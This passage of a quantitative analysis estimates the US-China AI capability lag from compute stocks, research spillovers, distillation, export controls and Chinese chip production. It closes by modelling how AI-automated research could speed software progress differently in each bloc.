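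The rows with 5-fold growth use the recent trend in training compute instead of the chip stock's growth. They are the best rows for comparison with past models, and they make 10 months a reasonable central prediction. Tripling is near the top of published estimates of software progress. If China's total includes the chips its developers rent abroad, the ratio falls to about 5.8 and the prediction to 9 months.

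Incomplete sharing adds a software gap to the compute gap. Let the research ratio also be 7.2 to 1 and the largest run's effective compute grow tenfold per year. The long-run lag is then:

| Spillover rate (σ) | r = 1.25 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 11 months |
| 0.25 | 17 months | 13 months |
| 0 | 23 months | 15 months |

Sharing ideas slowly sets a bloc back less than not sharing them at all. If every idea took six months to reach the other bloc and software efficiency doubled each year, the lag would grow by about two months.

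### The measured gap

The most careful measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. It estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the score that best explains each model's results. This allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. On this index, Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

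Such figures give the time since the leader had the follower's present capability, whereas the lag in the formula is the time until the follower reaches the leader's present capability. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same steady rate.

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives a preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3, calculated soon after the model's release. The score fell between those of two American models from earlier in the year, which puts the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the gap is only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

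CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a larger gap for DeepSeek V4, another leading Chinese model. In May 2026, it put the model about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Measurement | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
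| Epoch AI, ECI | Chinese and US, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Open-weight and closed, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3–6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and US models | About 8 months |
| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 and US models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3 and US models | 1.2–1.6 months |

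The open-weight figure is relevant because many of the best open models are Chinese, but it depends heavily on how the gap is converted to months. The average gap was 8 ECI points. The frontier has gained 14 points per year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points is seven months, not four. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the frontier moved faster than usual in 2026.

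Release dates also distort the measured gap. A backward-looking gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model is released, then widens by a month every month until the next one. Measurements taken just after a release, like those for Kimi K3, therefore show the gap at its narrowest.

Several widely quoted gaps are percentages, which don't measure time. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. Stanford's figure of 2.7% comes from Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. The best American model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and the best Chinese one had 1,464. A 39-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure has no such interpretation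 because the zero of an Arena score is arbitrary.

Training compute shows a much wider gap than capability. Epoch AI's estimates, some of them speculative, include:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

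Kimi K2 Thinking used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute. If both blocs had the same software and growth was tenfold per year, it would have lagged the American frontier by 14 months. The actual lag was about seven months, as the American frontier had reached the same score in spring 2025. The Chinese run was therefore as effective as a run about four times larger would have been with the same software as the American frontier and no other help.

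### Why the lag is shorter than predicted

The AI Futures Project says the big companies in both countries are all within about a year of each other because secrets leak. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly argues that most advances in one country quickly reach the other, and it estimates that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years. The formula gives the same range if effective compute grows between 3.3-fold and tenfold per year.

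But even full sharing (σ = 1) only makes the blocs' software equal, which still leaves a lag of about 10 months. The measured gap is also limited evidence about σ. If all sharing had stopped in October 2022, when the export controls began, with earlier knowledge still common to both sides, the lag by July 2026 would have been 19 months at Davidson's r but only 13 at GATE's. The measured gap is hard to reconcile with 19 months. But if returns to research are as low as GATE assumes, nearly four years without sharing would have added less than three months to the lag, and uncertainty about growth rates could easily hide a difference that small.

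If distillation, or training on the outputs of American models, makes a Chinese run three times as effective, the predicted lag falls from 10 months to between 4 and 5, a reduction that σ alone cannot produce. This is close to the lag scaling01 found for Kimi K3. Anthropic says that, besides talent, Chinese laboratories have kept up mainly because of distillation and loopholes in the export controls. It believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing off both. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these laboratories and wants stricter controls, but its lower figure is plausible. It cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would give America about 11 times China's compute, which implies a lag of 12 to 13 months if both blocs use the same software.

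Chan disagrees that distillation explains this much. He points to published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* likewise attributes part of Kimi K3's success, but far from all of it, to distillation from Claude.

Developers with few chips have a strong reason to use them well. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early case for this in *Whack-a-Chip*, using the example of Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent trained on Nvidia's weakened H20 chips. Tencent activated only part of the model for each input, used lower-precision numbers and divided the work efficiently among its chips. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was eroding the advantage that export controls were meant to protect.

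Epoch AI's data offers some support. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in 2025 and used almost the same training compute, yet the Chinese model scored 145 on the ECI and the American one scored 140. But the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, and gpt-oss-120b was not OpenAI's best model. The comparison also doesn't show how much of Qwen's performance came from Alibaba's own ideas and how much, if any, came from learning from other models' outputs.

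Astral Codex Ten rejects the scarcity argument on the grounds that American researchers also try as hard as they can to save compute, and that most claims of superior Chinese efficiency rest on miscounted chips. The AI Futures Project gives the example of DeepSeek, whose training budget was first reported as $6 million, though later analysis suggested that the company had spent closer to $1.6 billion. Anthropic adds that discovering better algorithms requires compute for experiments, so the side with more compute should find more of them.

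Tencent's case also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of scarcity from those of sharing, because the number format it used came from Google and the library for dividing the work came from Microsoft. Likewise, once a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American laboratories can halve their costs too, which leaves the ratio between the blocs unchanged.

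The AI Futures Project's forecast of a short lag relied on China pooling its chips, but the training runs of 2025 do not fit that explanation. xAI trained Grok 4 with 33 times as much compute as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, although the American stock was only about seven times China's. Alibaba therefore used a smaller fraction of its bloc's compute than xAI did. Pooling could shorten the lag in future, but it cannot explain the lag of models that Chinese companies trained separately.

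Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, which can make their models look better than they are. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 roughly matched American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but trailed them on others that CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, including private tests of reasoning and software engineering. Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks for Kimi K3 mostly covered vision and agent tasks. According to scaling01, they included no tests of long documents, cyber security or serious mathematics.

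Tests of hacking ability show how much this selection can matter. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 never gained full control in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average.

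Others think the convergence is real. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) stressed that the model had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that only a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had said Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier.

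Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier at the start of 2025 and later put the gap at 4 to 7 months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A constant benchmark bias toward open models could make the gap look too small but could not explain why it narrowed, so either the bias has grown or open models have gained ground. The evidence that this trend will continue is mixed, since scaling01 projects that Chinese models will overtake US models on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

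Public indices also miss models that developers hold back. Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated ECI score of 161, well above Kimi K3's 156. If Chinese models stay on their trend, scaling01 expects them to reach 161 in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The faster trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone would give a lag of just under 9 months.

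This forward-looking estimate is the closer match to the lag in the formula, and it agrees with the 10 months that a 7.2-fold compute advantage predicts for blocs with common software. The agreement does not establish that σ is close to 1, because a σ of 0.5 with Davidson's returns predicts 14 months, and a distillation multiplier of only 1.7 would bring that back to 11. If American developers cut off access to their models, the lag would stay near 10 months for blocs that share their research, but would rise to 14 if distillation has been making up for research they do not share.

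## Chip production and hardware research in two supply chains

Software improvements can spread between the blocs within months, but a bloc's compute stock grows only if it makes or buys chips faster than its old ones wear out. Dividing GATE's law for the compute stock by the stock itself gives the growth rate:

growth of Q = x − δ

Here x is the new compute added each year as a fraction of the existing stock, and δ is the fraction that wears out each year, 30%. A stock that grows 2.6-fold per year (a continuous rate of 0.96) needs new chips each year equal to 126% of the existing stock. Without new chips, a stock shrinks by 26% in a year.

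The 30% figure may be too high for modern hardware. The supercomputer chips behind *GATE*'s estimate lasted 2.8 years on average, but replacements installed from 2017 onward often lasted longer. The exact figure matters little for a bloc that more than doubles its stock every year, but much more for one whose supply of new chips is dwindling.

### The cost of expanding quickly

Chip factories and their suppliers cannot expand overnight, so GATE makes fast growth disproportionately expensive. The yearly cost of adding new chips is

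cost = Q / (χ × τ × H) × [(1 + τ × x)^χ − 1]

H is hardware efficiency, τ is an adjustment time of 2 years and χ is an exponent of 4, which determines how steeply costs rise. The adjustment time is based on a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI chose an exponent of 4 because it judges chips to be harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which it uses 2.

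Suppose two blocs divide the world's stock and its purchases of new chips in the same proportions. Then x is the same in both blocs as in the undivided world, and each bloc's cost is proportional to its stock. The two costs add up to the original one, so dividing the world this way adds no cost.

Unequal growth does cost something, because the faster bloc's extra cost is greater than the slower bloc's saving. Let one bloc have 90% of the stock and grow 3.5-fold per year while the other grows 2-fold. With 30% wear, x is 1.553 in the first bloc and 0.993 in the second, an average of 1.497. In units of Q/H, the costs are

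two blocs: 0.9 × 35.4 + 0.1 × 9.8 = 32.8

one world, same number of new chips: 31.7

The same number of chips costs 3.7% more in total with two supply chains than with one. At this pace, buying 1% more chips raises total spending by about 3%, so a fixed budget would buy 1.2% fewer chips with two supply chains.

| Larger bloc's share | Yearly growth of the two blocs | Extra cost of the same world total |
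|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 3.03× and 2.7× (2025 estimates) | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 3.5× and 2× | 3.7% |
| 0.50 | 3.5× and 2× | 15% |

The costs are less believable than the comparison between them. With GATE's defaults, growing 2.6-fold per year costs 15 times the price of the chips alone. The model still starts at a realistic pace, because it initially spends $200 billion to expand a stock worth $10 billion, which produces 2.7-fold growth. But the stock is that small because Epoch AI cut its estimate of the world's compute tenfold, so the high costs partly offset a low starting value.

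The formula also uses a bloc's installed chips as a stand-in for its capacity to make more. That is reasonable for the US-aligned bloc but not for China, where about 60% of the compute at the end of 2025 came from Nvidia chips, bought legally or smuggled. China can make far fewer chips than its stock implies, so direct forecasts of production are a better guide to its growth than GATE's cost curve.

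### Splitting hardware research

With Davidson's return of about 5 for hardware research, a leading bloc that lost 10% of the world's research would eventually have chips 59% (0.9^5) as efficient as in an undivided world. This loss looks far larger than any from software.

There seems to be no newer measurement of these returns. For GATE, Epoch AI used Davidson's estimate of 5.2, which comes from data on graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 and has a range of 4.3 to 7.1. GATE's lower return of 1.8 is for money, but a bloc that loses access to the other side's engineers loses the labour itself, so 5.2 is the right figure for a split. (By the same reasoning, the higher of the two software estimates, 1.25, applies when a bloc loses access to researchers.)

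But the loss builds up very slowly. In GATE, hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5% per year, and the weight of knowledge from before the split halves every 33 years. In Davidson's version, it halves about every 13 years. The table gives the leading bloc's hardware efficiency as a percentage of the one-world level.

| Research lost | Version | After 5 years | After 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
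| 10% | GATE, returns to labour | 95% | 90% | 58% |
| 10% | Davidson | 89% | 81% | 59% |
| 3% | GATE, returns to labour | 98% | 97% | 85% |
| 3% | Davidson | 96% | 94% | 86% |

Even the 11% loss after five years would delay the frontier by less than a month if compute grows 2.6-fold and software 2-fold per year.

A loss of 10% is also probably too high. None of the five firms whose research budgets *GATE* lists is Chinese, and together they spent about $37 billion in 2022. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers need to print the most advanced chips economically. No source gives China's share of leading-edge research, but production capacity is a rough guide. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from IFP, a Washington think tank that favours export controls, estimates that the US and its partners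 have 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processors, adjusted for quality. That puts China's share of production capacity near 3%.

Much of China's research also repeats work that TSMC and ASML finished years ago, so losing access to it does not set the leader back. The exceptions are areas where Huawei is trying something new, such as linking thousands of chips optically or stacking processors on top of one another. But even with stacking, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship AI processors in 2028, two years before Huawei.

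A split could do more damage through lost sales than through lost ideas. According to IFP, several US and allied makers of chip-making equipment earned well over 40% of their 2024 revenue in China. Losing those sales would reduce the income that funds their research. If research budgets fell by 10% as a result, hardware would be about 2% less efficient after five years and 17% less efficient in the long run, based on GATE's return to research spending.

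Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. With efficiency growing 27.5% per year, that lag is a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. The gap appears slightly larger in operations per dollar, where Nvidia's B300 outperforms Huawei's Ascend 950DT by a factor of about 3.4 if the Huawei chip costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes. The two chips are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar, which often matters more for running models than for training them.

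A constant lag in years reduces how much compute Chinese money can buy, but not how fast that amount grows. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that compute cost Chinese companies only about 60% more than it would have without export controls. At the time, they could still get many foreign chips, so the extra cost should grow as they come to rely on domestic ones.

### How many chips China can make

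Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese foundry SMIC increasingly makes its processors. Advanced AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. CXMT, China's main HBM producer, has only begun to make it in quantity.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equal to 23 million, so Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, it would be 6%. Most of Huawei's chips do not use Chinese HBM:

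| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that China can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before a US ban took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would have produced about 120,000 H100-equivalents this year and would produce just under 1 million in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

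The 2028 figure assumes that CXMT expands HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's output in 2028, and a smaller producer, XMC, adds a tenth as much. On these assumptions, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, because Huawei's processors fall further behind. Multiplying the two gives a total compute advantage of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

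Foundry capacity appears to be less of a limit than memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips.

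Huawei's share is also small in other forecasts. The Council on Foreign Relations put Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, this forecast already assumed highly optimistic production of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027.

However, forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. The two forecasts for 2026 that IFP collected in October 2025 were equivalent to about 0.23 and 0.61 million H100s, both well below Epoch AI's later estimate of 0.88 million. One reason is that Huawei got around the memory shortage by designing the 950PR to use slower memory.

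Production is also growing quickly from a low base. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. Bernstein Research projects that China's production capacity will exceed its own demand by 2028, according to Forkast. That could happen even if Huawei's output were only 1% of Nvidia's, because the projection compares capacity with how much Chinese companies want to buy. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. This 60% increase is close to the growth in computing power that Epoch AI's figures imply for the same year.

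Huawei's share falls from 4% to 1% because Epoch AI's 2028 figure leaves out chips that use foreign HBM or the slower memory, not because China's own supply chain grows slowly. The part of Huawei's output that uses Chinese HBM grows about 2.9-fold per year between 2026 and 2028, while Nvidia's total grows about 2.1-fold.

### A range for China's growth

The table adds the expected supply for 2026 to China's 1.73 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It assumes that other Chinese chipmakers together produce half as much compute as Huawei, the ratio Bernstein estimated for 2025.

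| Supply in 2026 | New H100-equivalents | Growth of China's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median for Huawei, no smuggling | 1.3 million | 1.8× |
| The same, with as much smuggling as in 2025 | 1.8 million | 2.0× |
| Top of the range for Huawei, 4% of US-designed chips smuggled | 3.1 million | 2.8× |

IFP assumed the 4% based on the proportion that China smuggled in 2024. The top row would be higher if China had bought many chips legally. Three million Nvidia H200s, a quantity CFR considered, would have raised growth in the middle case to about 3.8-fold. US export policy can therefore change China's growth rate more than Huawei's production can.

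Growth could be much slower after 2026. If smuggling had already stopped and Chinese companies had only domestic HBM from 2027, China's working stock would shrink slightly in 2027 and grow only 1.3-fold per year on average from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. This estimate interpolates Epoch AI's forecast and allows for 30% wear.

China's compute stock could grow faster near the end of the decade. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If other Chinese firms keep pace, the country's stock would grow about 2.5-fold in 2029 and 3.5-fold in 2030. Huawei's output in 2030 would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

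A reasonable range through 2028 is therefore 1.3-fold to 2.8-fold per year, with a central value of 2-fold. Most of that range is below the world's latest rate of 2.6-fold, so China's share would probably fall, which would delay any overtaking. The AI Futures Project expects significant Chinese production in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its controls poorly, and chip independence only in the late 2030s if it enforces them well.

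These figures may overstate China's growth in training compute. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the 950PR, a chip designed mainly for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads its input. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

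### Where withheld chips go

Export controls also affect the leading bloc's growth, depending on what happens to the chips that Chinese companies would have bought. Nvidia may sell them to other customers, or it may never make them. A two-bloc model can represent this with a diversion rate, α, the fraction of withheld compute that the leading bloc absorbs.

Let P be the yearly output of US-designed chips without controls, and w the fraction that would go to China. If controls stop all those sales, the leading bloc's growth rate is

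growth of Q_A = (1 − w + α × w) × P / Q_A − δ

For example, IFP forecast that US companies would produce 26.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. In one of its scenarios, China buys 26% of Nvidia's output, or about 16% of all US-designed chips. The table shows how much each bloc's compute stock grows over the year, treating everyone outside China as the leading bloc. Neither the table nor the estimates of the starting stocks account for chips wearing out.

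| | New chips for the leading bloc | Growth of its stock | Growth of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 21.8 million | 2.15× | 2.30× |
| Controls, α = 0 | 21.8 million | 2.15× | 2.09× |
| Controls, α = 0.5 | 24.0 million | 2.27× | 2.19× |
| Controls, α = 1 | 26.1 million | 2.38× | 2.30× |

If export controls mean that the withheld chips are never made, the world's compute grows more slowly, but compute at the frontier grows at the same rate as before. If the leading bloc gets all of those chips instead, frontier compute grows faster while the world total grows at the same rate. A model with a single global compute stock would get both cases wrong.

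The faster growth is temporary. If controls withhold the same fraction of output every year, the leading bloc's stock settles at 1 + αw/(1 − w) times its former path and then grows at the old rate. With full absorption, the stock ends up 20% larger. If compute grows 2.6-fold and software 2-fold per year, the bloc then reaches each threshold 1.3 months sooner.

There is good evidence that α is high in the short run. IFP points out that chips for China and chips for everyone else compete for the same advanced wafers, packaging and HBM. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) likewise concluded that Chinese demand would compete directly with existing customers because supply was so tight. According to the financial research service Fintool, Nvidia told Reuters that H200 sales to China would not affect American supply, but Nvidia had an interest in saying so because it wanted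 permission to sell.

Nvidia's later decisions are consistent with diversion. In March 2026, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin. At that point, Nvidia had US licences to send only small numbers of H200s to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the acting chief executive, Colette Kress, ended those sales altogether in November. Because Nvidia had already moved capacity, ending the sales probably freed few additional chips.

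α can even be greater than 1. Nvidia makes the H20, at 0.15 of an H100, by weakening a much more powerful chip. If the same materials go into a full-strength chip instead, the leading bloc could gain more than six times as much compute as China loses. The B30A, a weakened chip that Nvidia proposed for China in 2025, would not have this effect. It would have half the processors and memory of a B300 and half the performance.

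In the long run, α should be lower, because Chinese orders would help pay for new factories. GATE's cost curve gives a rough idea of how much lower. At 2.6-fold growth, a 10% higher price brings forth about 4.7% more new chips, a supply elasticity of 0.47. If ε is the elasticity of demand outside China, a standard supply-and-demand calculation gives

α = (1 − w) × ε / [0.47 + (1 − w) × ε]

If w is 16% and ε is 1, α is 0.64. An ε of 1 means that a 10% lower price leads other customers to buy about 10% more. α falls to 0.47 if ε is 0.5 and rises to 0.78 if ε is 2. With α at 0.64, controls on 16% of US chip output would bring the frontier's thresholds forward by about 26 days.

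## Feedback from AI systems that do AI research

More chips allow a larger training run. Once AI systems can do research, the same chips can also run those systems and test their ideas. A bloc with more compute then improves its software faster, so the size of its compute stock affects how fast the frontier advances as well as when it reaches each threshold.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a human researcher's daily work. If expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's, that output is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. If both blocs had the same software, a bloc with nine times the compute could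 run nine times as many AI researchers.

### The time to runaway growth

In GATE, software efficiency grows at the rate θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ, where I is research investment. If AI systems do all the research, I is proportional to the number of AI researchers that a bloc can run, which is its compute times its software efficiency. Substituting Q × S for I gives

growth of S = k × Q^α × S^ε

with α = λ and ε = λ − φ. (These exponents have nothing to do with the diversion rate and demand elasticity used for chip sales.) Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation and holds compute constant, because he assumes that it grows much more slowly than software in such a feedback loop.

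Better software lets the bloc run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it also makes further improvements harder to find. If ε is positive, the extra researchers outweigh the added difficulty and growth accelerates. The condition ε > 0 is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/φ is the return to research.

Suppose that compute is fixed and the blocs share nothing. Adding up the time that each small improvement takes, from today's software S₀ to infinity, gives

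time to runaway = 1 / (ε × k × Q^α × S₀^ε) = 1 / (ε × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Growth is twice as fast as at the start when half of this time has passed, and ten times as fast when nine-tenths has. Software cannot really become infinitely good, and Ord treats such a date as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before then.

A bloc with a share s of the world's compute has s × Q in place of Q, so its time to runaway is s^(−α) times as long. With α = 0.5, a takeoff that would last 3 years on the whole world's compute lasts

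3 × 0.72^(−0.5) = 3.5 years for the United States alone

3 × 0.90^(−0.5) = 3.2 years for everyone outside China

The same factor applies to every software milestone, even if ε is zero or negative and there is no runaway growth. A smaller compute stock delays the start and end of takeoff about equally when humans do the research, but lengthens the takeoff itself when AI does it.

A follower with a ninth of the leader's compute needs 9^0.5 = 3 times as long as the leader, or about 9.5 years. Its software initially grows a third as fast as the leader's, but only 1/21 as fast by the time the leader's growth has sped up tenfold.

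The value of α is uncertain. GATE's λ is about 0.4 for research labour (0.14 for money), while Davidson's equation implies 1. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, an average across three fields of AI research. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

| α | s = 0.90 | s = 0.72 | Follower's time, as a multiple of the leader's |
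|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.1 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 3.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 years | 4.2 years | 9.0 |
| 1.4 | 3.5 years | 4.8 years | 21.7 |

The 3-year figure is Davidson's median and is only an example, because his simulations also include rising investment. A forecaster who estimates k from recent progress at American laboratories should not apply the factor, because those laboratories never had China's chips. In that case, the leading bloc takes 3 years, and a world with pooled compute would take 2.5 years at s = 0.72.

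The formula also applies to companies. OpenAI has about 12% of the American stock, so if American companies learned nothing from each other, OpenAI would take 2.9 times as long as a single project with all the American chips. That is much larger than the factor of 1.18 from separating the United States from the rest of the world, although companies in one country do learn a lot from each other.

A follower can put more of its chips into research, but the gain is limited. A developer that already uses half of its chips for research and training, as OpenAI did in 2025, could speed up its research by at most a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, by moving the other half to research. That is not enough to make up for a threefold disadvantage.

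### Adding growth in compute

If the bloc's compute grows at a continuous rate g, the time to runaway becomes

T = ln(1 + α × g × T_fixed) / (α × g)

where T_fixed is the time with constant compute. The table uses α = 0.5.

| | Compute fixed | Compute grows 2.6× per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world's compute | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
| s = 0.90 | 3.2 years | 1.9 years |
| s = 0.72 | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
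| Follower with 10% | 9.5 years | 3.6 years |

Growth in compute makes the split matter less, because a bloc with fewer chips soon has as many as the larger stock had at the start. This growth cuts the delay for the United States alone from 6.4 months to 2.5. It also limits the delay to at most ln(1/s) / g, which is 4.1 months here, however slow the feedback is. This limit equals the delay for a training run with constant software.

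The follower gains the most from growth, but only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. If China's stock doubles each year, which is near the middle of the plausible range through 2028, the follower takes 4.2 years instead of 3.6.

### Adding shared research

With a spillover rate of σ, the leader's software grows at the rate

k × (Q_A × S_A + σ × Q_B × S_B)^λ × S_A^(−φ)

and the follower's equation is the same with A and B exchanged. With full sharing (σ = 1), both blocs reach runaway growth after 3 years, as in a one-world model. With σ = 0.5 and fixed compute, a leader with 90% of the world's compute takes about 3.1 years.

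Partial sharing changes the follower's prospects much more. As the leader's AI researchers multiply, so do the ideas that reach the follower. If the follower falls far behind, those ideas make its software grow faster than the leader's, and if it gets too close, its smaller workforce holds it back. The ratio between the two therefore settles at a constant. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

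x = [(q × x + σ) / (1 + σ × q × x)]^r

where x is the follower's software as a fraction of the leader's and q is the follower's compute as a fraction of the leader's. The table compares the result with human research, using q = 1/9 and r = 1.25.

| Spillover rate (σ) | Follower's software when humans do the research | When AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% of the leader's | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 46% |
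| 0.25 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 6% |
| 0 | 6% | Falls towards zero |

AI feedback barely widens the gap between the blocs if half of all research crosses between them, but widens it without limit if none does. A policy that cuts the share that crosses, σ, from 0.5 to 0.25 would more than halve the long-run ratio of the follower's software level to the leader's, though the ratio would settle only after software had improved by two or three orders of magnitude.

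### Returns to software research

Whether growth runs away depends on whether r is above 1, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his own estimate with those of Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below shows the time to runaway, calculated from the formula with α = 0.5, fixed compute and software that initially doubles every 4.5 months.

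| Estimate | r | Range | Time to runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 16 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.2 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.3 years |

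An r just above 1 therefore has little practical effect for many years. Chan and colleagues' values, a λ of 1.40 and a φ of 1.01, imply much faster progress. Each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. If that calculation describes the United States alone, pooling the whole world's compute would cut the time to 11 months.

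Chan and colleagues write that the true r could be lower than past estimates, which cover years when compute grew quickly and may count gains from larger training runs as software progress. The transformer, for example, helps far more at large scale than at small scale. The true r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out progress outside a model's initial training, such as better tools and fine-tuning.

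Tadepalli argues that r alone is not enough. In his model, AI progress raises the output of each chip on tasks AI can already do (efficiency) and enlarges the set of tasks it can do (capability). Research tasks are complements, so human-only tasks eventually limit overall progress unless AI takes them over quickly. Without efficiency gains, AI has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Growth accelerates on its own only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability are both above 1.

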